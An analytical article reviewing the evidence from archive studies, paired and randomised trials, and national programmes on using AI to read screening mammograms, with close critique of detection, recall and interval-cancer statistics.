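Results on old mammograms have failed to carry over to clinical practice before, with computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious places on a mammogram. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such system, the ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998. The radiologist would read the mammogram first and then look again at the places the software had marked, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998). Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that studies suggested this would raise detection from about 80 in every 100 cancers to almost 88.

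*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) examined earlier mammograms from 427 women whose cancers were later found by screening. Radiologists who reviewed them blind judged that 115 had warranted a recall, and the software had correctly marked 89 of those. The paper concluded that the software could have prevented 77% of the misses. This assumes that the radiologist would have acted on every correct mark, and counting every correct AI flag as a detected cancer makes the same assumption.

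In 2002, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD was used on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 it was used on 74% of those given to Medicare patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 exams read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, using registry data from 2003 to 2009.

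| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 4.1 | 4.1 |

CAD didn't improve any of these measures. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% versus 89.6%), though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. The study wasn't randomised, so unmeasured differences between the exams could have hidden a small benefit, but the results are still poor for a technology that cost more than $400 million a year.

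The likely explanation is the number of false marks. At best, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to pick out that mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Current AI makes far fewer false marks. Google's system made 0.12 per exam in women without cancer, while a British study of CAD found 1.59 per exam. But Warren and colleagues' results suggest that getting people to act on correct marks is still a problem.

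### Cancers that the old readers never verified

An archive records only the cancers that somebody found. Women whom the original readers cleared had no further tests, even if the AI would have flagged their mammograms. This causes an error called verification bias.

If researchers count only the cancers found at the original screening, two human readers together have a sensitivity of 100% before arbitration, because at least one of them must have flagged each cancer. The AI can match that sensitivity but not exceed it. The count also inflates the AI's own sensitivity, because it leaves out the cancers that people missed, many of which the AI would miss too. This is why the Google system's sensitivity fell from 91% to 54% with full follow-up.

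Longer follow-up helps, but it adds cancers that may not have been visible, or even present, on the day of screening. It can also count chance flags as detections. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI had flagged 25% of the women who later had interval cancers, but it had marked the exact location in only 58% of those cases, or about 15% of all the interval cancers. Since it also flagged nearly 6% of women without cancer, some of its correct flags were probably due to chance.

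Follow-up is never complete either. Kelly and colleagues replaced most women who had no later screen with similar women who had one, and added known interval cancers where the local records had too few. Both adjustments are sensible, but the researchers acknowledge that replacing women may have removed underserved women who couldn't attend regularly.

Verification bias does less damage to the Norwegian estimate of lost cancers, which needs to count only cancers that the two radiologists found.

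### Old machines and thresholds chosen afterwards

Hovda and colleagues ranked all the exams by score and then set the threshold so that exactly 70% fell below it. A live programme has to fix its threshold in advance, and the share of exams below it can change with the women screened, the X-ray machines or the software.

Even within the Google archive, the AI flagged 10.9% of exams from a newer model of Hologic machine and 6.3% from an older one. The newer machine produced only 4,692 of the exams, so the overall results mostly describe equipment that services were already replacing. When the researchers ran the software silently on live exams in 2023, with a threshold based on the old data, it initially flagged more than twice as many women as the first human reader.

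## Trials that put the same mammogram through both pathways

In a paired trial, each new mammogram goes through both the old reading method and the new one, and a woman goes on to further discussion or tests if either flags her. ScreenTrustCAD in Stockholm, AITIC in Córdoba and GEMINI in Aberdeen all used versions of this design. Unlike studies of old mammograms, such trials can show, at least in part, whether a live panel acts on the AI's flags and how radiologists read with the AI's marks in front of them.

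### Why pairing needs fewer women

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI product made by Lunit each read the exams of 55,581 women between April 2021 and June 2022, without access to the others' assessments. If any of the three flagged an exam, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's score and marks in view and decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower and colleagues recorded which readers flagged each exam so they could later work out what each combination of readers would have found.

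| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams flagged for discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 |
| Cancers found that two radiologists missed | – | 19 | 19 |
| Cancers missed that two radiologists found | – | 8 | 23 |

The last two rows follow from the total of 269 cancers that the three readers found between them. One radiologist and the AI found 19 cancers that the two radiologists missed, and missed eight that the two radiologists found. Both pairs found the other 242, so the comparison between the pairs depends on the 27 cancers that only one pair found.

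A paired trial, which puts the same mammograms through both pathways, is far more precise than one that compares separate groups, where one group may happen to include more women with cancer. Suppose the two pathways find *A* and *B* cancers, and *d* cancers are found by only one of them. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio *A*/*B* is about √(*d* / *AB*) in a paired trial and √(1/*A* + 1/*B*) with separate groups. For ScreenTrustCAD, the standard error is about 0.020 with the paired design and would be about 0.088 with separate groups.

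The paired trial gave a ratio of 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09. Two separate groups of 55,581 women would have given an interval from about 0.88 to 1.24, which is too wide to rule out a serious loss. Matching the paired trial's precision would take about a million women in each group.

One radiologist plus AI would have passed with almost any non-inferiority margin, not just the 15% used. This pairing sent 21% more exams to discussion than two radiologists did, but the panels recalled 4% fewer women. Per 100,000 women, it saves 100,000 readings and adds 1,562 discussions. Even if a discussion takes as long as five readings, the saving is large. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in June 2023.

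### No interval cancers to compare

Pairing also makes it impossible to compare the pathways' interval cancers. Suppose the AI clears a mammogram on which a radiologist spots a tumour, and the woman is treated within weeks. The trial can't show whether, with the AI as the only reader, she would have found a lump 18 months later, had the cancer detected at her next screen, or never been troubled by it. Interval cancers can occur only in women whom both pathways cleared, so each one counts equally against both.

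A paired trial can compare two sensitivities, though it can't measure sensitivity itself either. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, describe how this works in trials that verify only positive results. The unknown total number of cancers is the same for both tests, so it cancels when you divide one sensitivity by the other.

The lack of interval cancer data matters most when a new method finds more cancers. *Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* (Farber, Houssami and colleagues, 2022) proposes reading the detection rate and the interval cancer rate together to judge whether the extra cancers were dangerous. A paired trial provides only the detection rate. To compare interval cancer rates, researchers have to assign different women to each pathway and wait for interval cancers to appear.

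### What "AI alone" did in Stockholm

For AI alone, the ratio of cancers found was 0.98 (interval 0.93 to 1.04), well within the 15% margin. It would have failed the 5% margin that AITIC used, which is roughly the margin needed to preserve half of the second reader's contribution.

AI alone found 19 cancers that the two radiologists missed, but it missed 23 that they found, a net loss of four. Those 23 were among the 52,419 exams the AI passed, or 0.44 per 1,000. Under a real AI-alone policy, nobody would have looked at those exams. The true number may be higher than 23, because the panels could see the AI's low score when they discussed an exam that only a radiologist had flagged, and they may have dismissed some real cancers because of it.

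The 47% fall in recalls is even harder to apply to a programme without first readers. The panels dismissed 79% of the women without a cancer diagnosis whom the AI flagged, compared with 64% of those whom the two radiologists flagged. A panel that didn't know two colleagues had already judged the mammogram normal would probably recall more women, and might find more cancers too.

The AI-alone result shows that one AI product, on one make of X-ray machine, was about as good as two radiologists at choosing which exams radiologists should discuss. This result is impressive, given that the hospital's radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience, but it is much weaker evidence for sending 94% of women home with no human reading. Dembrower and colleagues say that an AI-only system would first have to take account of earlier mammograms and clinical information such as current symptoms. *Ten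 Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to support replacing the radiologist with autonomous AI.

### Clearing exams in Córdoba

AITIC came closer to testing AI-cleared exams. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial included 31,301 women in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024 and assessed each woman's exam in two ways. In the standard pathway, two radiologists read every exam without AI. In the AI pathway, Transpara, an AI product, first scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

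Radiologists read every exam in the standard pathway, including those the AI had cleared. If a radiologist flagged one of the cleared exams, the woman still had her tests, so researchers could count the cancers that relying on the AI would have missed. The trial excluded women with breast implants or symptoms, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

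The software cleared 19,917 exams, which cut human readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI pathway found 228 cancers and the standard pathway 198, or 7.3 and 6.3 per 1,000. The AI pathway was clearly better on detection, but recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is a relative increase of 14.8%, so recall failed the trial's non-inferiority test, which had a 5% margin. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall was non-inferior, which can't be right with that margin.

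Recall went up even though the AI pathway recalled nobody from almost two-thirds of the exams. All of its roughly 1,720 recalls came from the 11,384 exams that people read, so the radiologists recalled about 15% of those women. The rules in Córdoba encourage high recall. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) explain in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* that the programme has no arbitration and one reader's flag is enough for a recall. A programme with panels like Stockholm's might avoid the increase, but its panels would probably also dismiss some of the extra cancers.

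AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes an earlier simulation on archived tomosynthesis exams from Córdoba. The AI cleared the least suspicious exams and recalled the most suspicious ones by itself, and recalls fell by 16.7%. In the live trial, however, recall for tomosynthesis hardly changed. A simulation like this can show which recalls would disappear if the AI cleared exams, but not how many new ones radiologists would make with the AI's help.

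### Thirty more cancers, and eleven in cleared exams

The AI pathway's lead of 30 cancers combines two largely unrelated effects. Sorting the cancers by whether a person read the exam in the AI pathway separates the two effects.

| Cancers | In the 19,917 cleared exams | In the 11,384 exams read with AI | All exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both pathways | 0 | 174 | 174 |
| Found only by the AI pathway | 0 | 54 | 54 |
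| Found only by double reading without AI | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Net change under the AI pathway | −11 | +41 | +30 |

The AI pathway couldn't find a cancer in an exam it had cleared, so all 54 of its extra cancers came from exams that two radiologists read with the AI's help. Those radiologists missed 13 cancers that the unaided readers caught, so the net gain from assistance was 41. The pathway missed another 11 because the AI had cleared those exams. A programme could aim for the gain without the loss by having radiologists read every exam with the AI's help.

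*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the AI against 54 missed without it. This leaves out the other 13 that the AI pathway missed. It also weighs a benefit of AI assistance against a harm of removing readers, although finding the 54 cancers did not require leaving the other exams unread. The comparison would be fairer for a programme with too few radiologists to read every exam twice without AI help, but such a programme should also consider having one person read the low-scoring exams.

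Eleven cancers in 19,917 cleared exams is 0.55 per 1,000, with a margin of error from roughly 0.3 to 1.0. Since each cleared exam saves two readings, the programme would save about 3,600 readings for every cancer lost. At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds per reading, that is about 25 hours of a radiologist's time. Some programmes might accept that trade-off, but they need to know it first, and a non-inferiority test on total detection doesn't measure it. On a rough calculation, the AI pathway could have lost about 30 of the cancers that double reading found (15%) in the cleared exams and still met its 5% margin, because gains in the other exams would have offset the loss.

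The rate of 0.55 is also more than three times the 0.15 per 1,000 that Hovda and colleagues found when they cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of archived Norwegian exams. Tomosynthesis seems to explain much of the difference. Nine of the 11 lost cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, which made up less than half of the exams cleared. The workload reductions Allegretto gives for each technique imply about 1.0 lost cancers per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and 0.2 per 1,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. Both estimates are rough, and the second depends on just two cancers, but it is close to the Norwegian rate.

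About 28 of the 30 extra cancers, and practically all the extra recalls, came from ordinary mammography rather than tomosynthesis. A programme that used only tomosynthesis would have avoided 65.5% of its readings and found about the same number of cancers overall, but it would have left nine cancers that a reader could have seen in exams that nobody read. Such a programme would be mistaken to rely on the trial's combined detection figure.

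Córdoba's recall rule may also have raised the count of lost cancers. According to ScreenPoint Medical, ten of the 11 (91%) were flagged by only one of the two unaided readers. A consensus meeting might have dismissed some of those flags, and those cancers would then not have been counted as lost. Both readers had independently flagged the eleventh, so it was probably not a subtle case.

Some of the extra cancers may not have been worth finding. OncoDaily reports 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ under the AI pathway, which works out at about 16 and 14 extra cases. Carcinomas in situ, which may never do harm, made up almost half of the net gain. The AI pathway also found a higher proportion of small, low-grade cancers that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. This could mean earlier treatment for women who needed it or more treatment for women who didn't, and we can't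 tell which without data on interval cancers.

### Why the comparison readers must not see the score

AITIC could count the cancers in cleared exams only because two radiologists read those exams without seeing the AI's results. An earlier study from the same unit suggests that seeing those results can substantially change what radiologists detect. In the year before AITIC began, two radiologists read every exam with AI support. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared 11,998 of these exams with the same number from the previous year, matched for age, breast density and type of exam. Cancer detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000 exams, and recall rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. The earlier year ran from March 2020 to March 2021, so some of the increase may reflect the pandemic's effect on who came for screening and when.

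The software rated 7,917 of the 11,998 exams as low-risk, a share similar to the one it cleared in AITIC. The radiologists found 108 cancers, but only one was in this group, or 0.13 per 1,000 low-risk exams. At AITIC's rate, they would have found four or five. Chance could explain the difference, but the radiologists could see the low-risk rating, and they may have looked less carefully and missed cancers because of it.

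A programme therefore can't use the cancers its AI-supported readers find in the low-scoring group to estimate how many it would miss by clearing those exams without a human reader. If those readers defer to the score, the group will look safer than it is. The programme needs readers who don't know the score, as AITIC had, and enough low-scoring exams to narrow the margin of error, which in AITIC ran from 0.3 to 1.0 per 1,000.

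According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot's team called for automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the AI's performance to be in place before a programme stops having radiologists read these exams. A radiologist who opens a blurred or badly positioned mammogram can ask for another one, so an exam that nobody opens needs some other safeguard against poor images.

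### Adding a reading and removing one

GEMINI measured the benefit of adding an AI check separately from the effect of removing a reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women screened in the Aberdeen area in 2023. Every woman had ordinary double reading, with arbitration if the readers disagreed, and none of these readers saw the AI's result. If the woman was not going to be recalled but the AI had flagged her exam, two or three senior readers reviewed it again with the AI's marks.

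In this extra review of 1,345 exams, the senior readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by routine reading. That is 10.4% more, or one more cancer per 1,000 women. This part of the study was live, so these are diagnosed cancers, unlike the 231 extra flags in Kelly and colleagues' simulation with Google's AI.

The AI's contribution is a little hard to isolate from the number alone. For four of the 11 cancers, a human arbitrator had already decided against recall. After the AI flagged these exams, a panel of senior readers reviewed them with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes. Such a panel might have found some of the four without any marks from the AI. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, but only one of those had the highest grade. The other four were carcinomas in situ, three of them high-grade. However, Times Higher Education's *Pioneering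 study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), a statement from the research team, describes most of the 11 as invasive and high grade.

De Vries and colleagues simulated removing the second reader. They saved the AI's result for every exam and calculated what would have happened if it had replaced the second reader's result whenever it matched the first reader's. A more cautious version made the replacement only when both results were normal. By varying these rules, the thresholds and the use of the extra review, they assessed 17 workflows: two with the extra review only, five with replacement only and ten with both. They call the replacement rules "triage", but the AI is serving as a second reader, since one person still reads every exam. None of the 17 workflows allows exams to be cleared by AI alone.

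The workflow that the researchers had chosen in advance as the main one combined the cautious rule with the extra review.

| Change from routine double reading | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review only | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Cautious replacement only | 0 | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both together | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |

These figures let a programme judge each change separately. The extra review finds more cancers but leads to more recalls, and the replacement saves work without losing any of the 106 cancers. Because the replacement lost none, the extra review's gains are not masking losses in the combined result. The estimate of no losses is still imprecise, since by the rule of three, losing none of 106 cancers is compatible with a true loss of almost 3%. One of the more aggressive replacement rules, which cut readings by 44%, did miss a cancer.

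The 31% saving assumes that one person carries out each extra review. In the study, two or three people did, which would reduce the saving to 25% with two or 19% with three. The saving would shrink further across a whole programme, because the AI rejected about one exam in ten as outside its intended use, and those exams would still need two human readers.

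## Randomised trials and screening programmes in routine use

Unlike a paired trial, a randomised trial can compare interval cancers, because each woman goes through only one pathway. Chance decides which one, so the two groups should start with about the same number of cancers, including those that no mammogram could show. If one group later has clearly more interval cancers, the reading method is the likely reason.

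Randomising also makes the reading more realistic. Readers in ScreenTrustCAD always had a colleague reading the same exam, but a radiologist in a randomised trial may be the only person to read an exam, and may therefore take more care or rely more on the software.

### One reader for most women in MASAI

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022, half to ordinary double reading and half to an AI pathway. In the AI pathway, Transpara first scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious places on the images, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The pathway cut human readings by 44%, which implies that about 12% of exams got two readers.

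Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed the women for two years and reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the rest come from the trial team.

| | AI pathway | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
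| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI pathway found 29% more cancers at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That difference had not quite reached statistical significance (P = 0.052). Recall was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

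### Why 82 against 93 means "no worse"

Gommers and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the AI pathway would pass if the trial could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate in the AI group to that in the control group was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The pathway passed because the upper limit was just below 1.20.

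The trial did not prove a reduction, because the same confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up in about four trials out of ten (P = 0.41). Lund University's announcement is nevertheless headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, calls the 12% fall a clinically relevant improvement. The European position paper more accurately calls it nonsignificant.

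The fall looks larger among the more dangerous interval cancers. The AI group had 38 large ones, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues rightly present these counts as descriptive only. A rough confidence interval for the aggressive subtypes runs from about half as many in the AI group to 8% more. The lower counts are encouraging, and a larger trial should check whether the difference holds.

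A trial would need roughly 580,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction in interval cancers at Swedish rates. MASAI had about 53,000 in each group. With so few interval cancers, even the 20% non-inferiority margin was hard to meet. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, the upper confidence limit for the ratio between them would have been about 1.35, and the AI pathway would have failed. It needed at least 11% fewer interval cancers than double reading to pass, and it had 12% fewer.

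So MASAI is good evidence against a large rise in interval cancers. It is weaker on two other points that matter for removing readers.

MASAI's AI pathway both removed the second reader from most exams and gave the remaining readers the AI's marks. In AITIC, the marks helped readers find more extra cancers than were missed in the exams the AI cleared, and the same could have happened in MASAI on a smaller scale. No second reader independently read MASAI's low-scoring exams, so the trial can't show how many cancers a second reader would have found in them. A programme that copied the triage without the marks could not rely on MASAI's result.

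Second, a person read every exam in MASAI. The published totals don't show whether most of the cancers that the software scored below 10 were invisible to everyone or whether the single reader was catching a few of them every month. MASAI therefore supports going from two readers to one for most women, but it didn't test removing the human reader entirely.

Miranda Gómez notes that the trial was also limited to one country, one AI product, one type of mammography machine, and radiologists with moderate to high experience. The radiologists' experience probably matters most, since a pathway that leaves most exams to a single reader depends heavily on that reader. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, and that it is "a rather low bar to get started" because it mainly means connecting the software to existing IT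 systems. The British test of Google's AI on live exams suggests that getting started is harder than this, because the first threshold flagged far too many women.

### EDITH

EDITH will test AI with a wider range of products, machines and readers. The planned enrolment is 660,000 women at about 30 British screening centres. Its ISRCTN trial registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gave May 2026 as the date of first enrolment. However, the University of Cambridge announced on 23 November that the trial had started in Cambridgeshire, the first area to take part (Zhang, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed on 4 December that recruitment had begun.

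The trial has three arms:

- In the control arm, two people read each mammogram.
- In the second-reader arm, one person reads the mammogram and the AI then looks for cancers that person may have missed.
- In the triage arm, the AI goes first. One person reads the exam if the AI rates cancer unlikely and two people read it if the AI rates cancer likely. They know the rating. An exam with a very high score always goes to arbitration.

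In both AI arms, disagreements go to human arbitrators. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This can apply only to exams that a reader or the AI has flagged, because many women in the AI arms will get a normal result after only one person has read their exam. No arm lets the AI clear an exam that nobody has read.

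EDITH randomises clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day gets the same pathway. This is easier for staff than switching procedures between women. But women at the same clinic may share a machine and a reader, so 100 of them provide a little less information than 100 women randomised separately. The analysis will allow for this.

The trial will randomly assign one AI product to each centre. Every centre runs all three arms, so differences between centres can't distort the comparison of AI with double reading, but they could easily distort a comparison between products. Each product will be used at only a few of the 30 centres, and one might happen to be assigned to those with the best radiologists. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will therefore run the competing products on the same stored mammograms. This will rank the software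 fairly, but Warren and colleagues' arbitration study showed that little of a product's lead on stored images may remain once people review its flags.

The software will be unable to process some exams, for example because the woman has breast implants. Two people will read these exams, but the analysis will still count them in the AI arm. This is sensible because a programme that adopts AI will have such exams too, and excluding them would overstate the saving.

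EDITH has two main outcomes, recall and cancer detection, with a separate threshold for each. An AI arm counts as non-inferior on recall if it leads to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women, a rise of about 6% from England's current recall rate. Patient and public representatives helped to choose this margin, unlike the one in ScreenTrustCAD. For cancer detection, the researchers will test whether AI is better, and they regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful difference, a figure they took from MASAI.

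Testing for superior detection is an odd fit for a trial about saving work. An arm that found as many cancers as two human readers, with half the reading, would fail the test, though many programmes would welcome that result. The registry entry doesn't specify how many fewer cancers an arm could find and still be acceptable. The trial's size makes up for much of this. With 220,000 women in each arm, a finding of no difference would rule out a loss of more than about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women, or 6%, before allowing for the clinic-day design. That is close to the margin needed to preserve half of the second reader's contribution.

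The main analysis will take place before all the interval cancers have been counted. Enrolment runs until November 2028 and England's screening interval is three years, so the count can't be complete before late 2031. At about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each arm should have about 660, and the trial could estimate the ratio between two arms to within about 11% either way. That would be far more precise than MASAI's estimate, but the trial would still have only about a 60% chance of clearly detecting a true reduction of 12%.

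According to Zhang, the NHS will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method. Before it sees the detection results, the NHS should decide whether that standard requires waiting for data on interval cancers. It will face pressure not to wait. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

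### Programmes that already use AI

Several programmes have started using AI routinely without waiting for a trial like EDITH. Their results cover ordinary radiologists, busy clinics and women whom trials might leave out. Without randomisation, though, women whose mammograms are read with AI may differ from those whose mammograms are read without it, and this problem takes a different form in each programme.

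| Programme | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists chose when to use AI | 5.7 | 6.7 | Two people, as before |
| Denmark | Before and after | 7.0 | 8.2 | About a third less |
| Capio S:t Göran, Stockholm | Before and after, five years apart | 4.8 | 5.5 | One of two readers replaced |
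| ASSURE, United States | Before and after | 4.6 | 5.6 | One person, plus a second look at 8% of exams |

All four found more cancers with AI. None of these comparisons includes interval cancers.

#### Germany: radiologists who chose their cases

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study compared 260,739 exams where at least one of the two radiologists used the AI with 201,079 where neither did. The AI product was Vara, and its maker took part in the study. Hovda and colleagues later ran Vara on the Norwegian archive.

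The software tagged more than half of the exams as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Two people still read every exam, so the study tested adding AI to double reading and did not directly test removing a reader.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they decided which software to use. Some read all the tagged exams with the AI viewer and then switched to their old viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer couldn't zoom all four images together for most of the study, and marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in another when colleagues met to discuss a case. As a result, the harder exams, with more of the cancers, tended to end up in the group without AI.

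Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis with overlap weighting. They estimated each exam's chance of being read with the AI, given which radiologists read it and whether it carried the normal tag. They then gave the most weight to exams where that chance was close to 50%. The adjusted results differ greatly from those based on the raw counts.

| Per 1,000 women | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
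|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.0 | 6.4 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 5.7 | 6.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, as counted | 38.4 | 44.5 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 38.3 | 37.4 | −2.5% |

The finding that AI raised detection is fairly convincing, because the increase appears in the raw counts even though the radiologists' habits biased those counts against it. The finding that AI did not raise recalls depends entirely on the adjustment, which probably changed the result because the radiologists who used AI most also tended to recall more women. The researchers checked for leftover bias with a placebo analysis, in which AI could have had no effect, and found a 0.8% difference in detection. The margin of error ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

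The safety net gives a more direct measure of what the AI added. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This claim is probably too strong, since a second radiologist read the same exams and might have flagged some of the cancers anyway.

In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams the software had tagged as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. Without AI, they found 25 among 107,164 such exams, or 0.23 per 1,000. Chance can only just explain this difference, and radiologists using the AI may have overlooked cancers in exams tagged as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these exams, compared with 30 seconds on exams with neither a tag nor an alert.

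Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But the estimate counts as lost only the 20 cancers that radiologists found in these exams when they could see the tag. At the rate in the other group, about 36 would have been lost. As in AITIC, most of the apparent safety comes from offsetting the losses from unread exams with the gains from AI assistance.

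The company also updated the software ten times during the study, including three changes to the AI models, so the results come from a series of versions. Eisemann and colleagues planned to report interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

#### Denmark and Stockholm: before and after

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after AI was introduced. The European position paper gives a 34% fall in reading work and a 32% fall in false positives. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from other changes between the two periods, such as the mix of women screened, the time since their last screen, and the radiologists on duty.

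Results from Capio S:t Göran, the Stockholm hospital that replaced a reader with AI after ScreenTrustCAD, show how far a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Lunit's announcement, carried by Imaging Technology News (2024), compares July 2023 to March 2024 with July 2018 to March 2019. Cancer detection rose by 15%, recall fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, and reading time fell by 36%. In ScreenTrustCAD, which was a paired trial, one radiologist with AI had found only 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

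The paired figure is the better estimate of the AI's effect. The two periods in the later comparison are almost five years apart, with a pandemic in between, and the hospital's machines, staff and screening population could have changed. The announcement doesn't give the number of women screened in each period. If the hospital screened at the same pace as during ScreenTrustCAD, each period covered about 35,000 women, and chance alone could produce a 15% difference in detection.

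One of the published figures must also be wrong. According to the announcement, false positives fell from 89.6% to 78.0%, apparently as a share of recalls, and the share of recalls that turned out to be cancer rose from 16.9% to 22.1%. The two shares should add up to 100%. They do for the later period but not for the earlier one, where a cancer share of 16.9% would put false positives at about 83%.

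The evidence on workload is more believable, since reading time depends on how many people read each exam. Karin Dembrower, the radiologist who led the trial, said the change had ended evening and weekend overtime and eliminated a five-to-six-week wait for clinical mammograms. Eliminating that wait benefits women with symptoms, which interval cancer counts would not measure.

#### The United States: a second look for one exam in twelve

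The ASSURE study tested adding AI to breast cancer screening in the United States, where practices usually have no second reader to remove. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, studied 109 sites in four states that had adopted software from DeepHealth. The software showed its marks to the radiologist. If the radiologist cleared an exam with a high AI score, a breast imaging specialist reviewed it and could ask the radiologist to reconsider. About 8% of exams got this second review.

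The study compared 208,891 exams from August to December 2022 with 370,692 from before the software was in use. The detection rate rose by 21.6% (margin of error 12.9% to 31.0%), and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. Detection rose by a similar proportion among Black, Hispanic and white women, and among women with dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see.

The main source of bias is again the passage of time. Louis and colleagues reduced it by comparing the same sites and radiologists and adjusting for age, race and breast density, but they did not adjust for the time since each woman's last mammogram. A woman who has skipped a year or two is more likely to have a cancer that screening can detect, and the earlier period (September 2021 to May 2022) and the later one came at different stages of the recovery from the pandemic. This could have biased the result in either direction.

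Louis and colleagues are right that a double-blind randomised trial was impossible, because radiologists can't use the software without knowing it. But a randomised trial doesn't need to be double-blind. MASAI randomised more than 100,000 women, although its radiologists knew when they were using AI.

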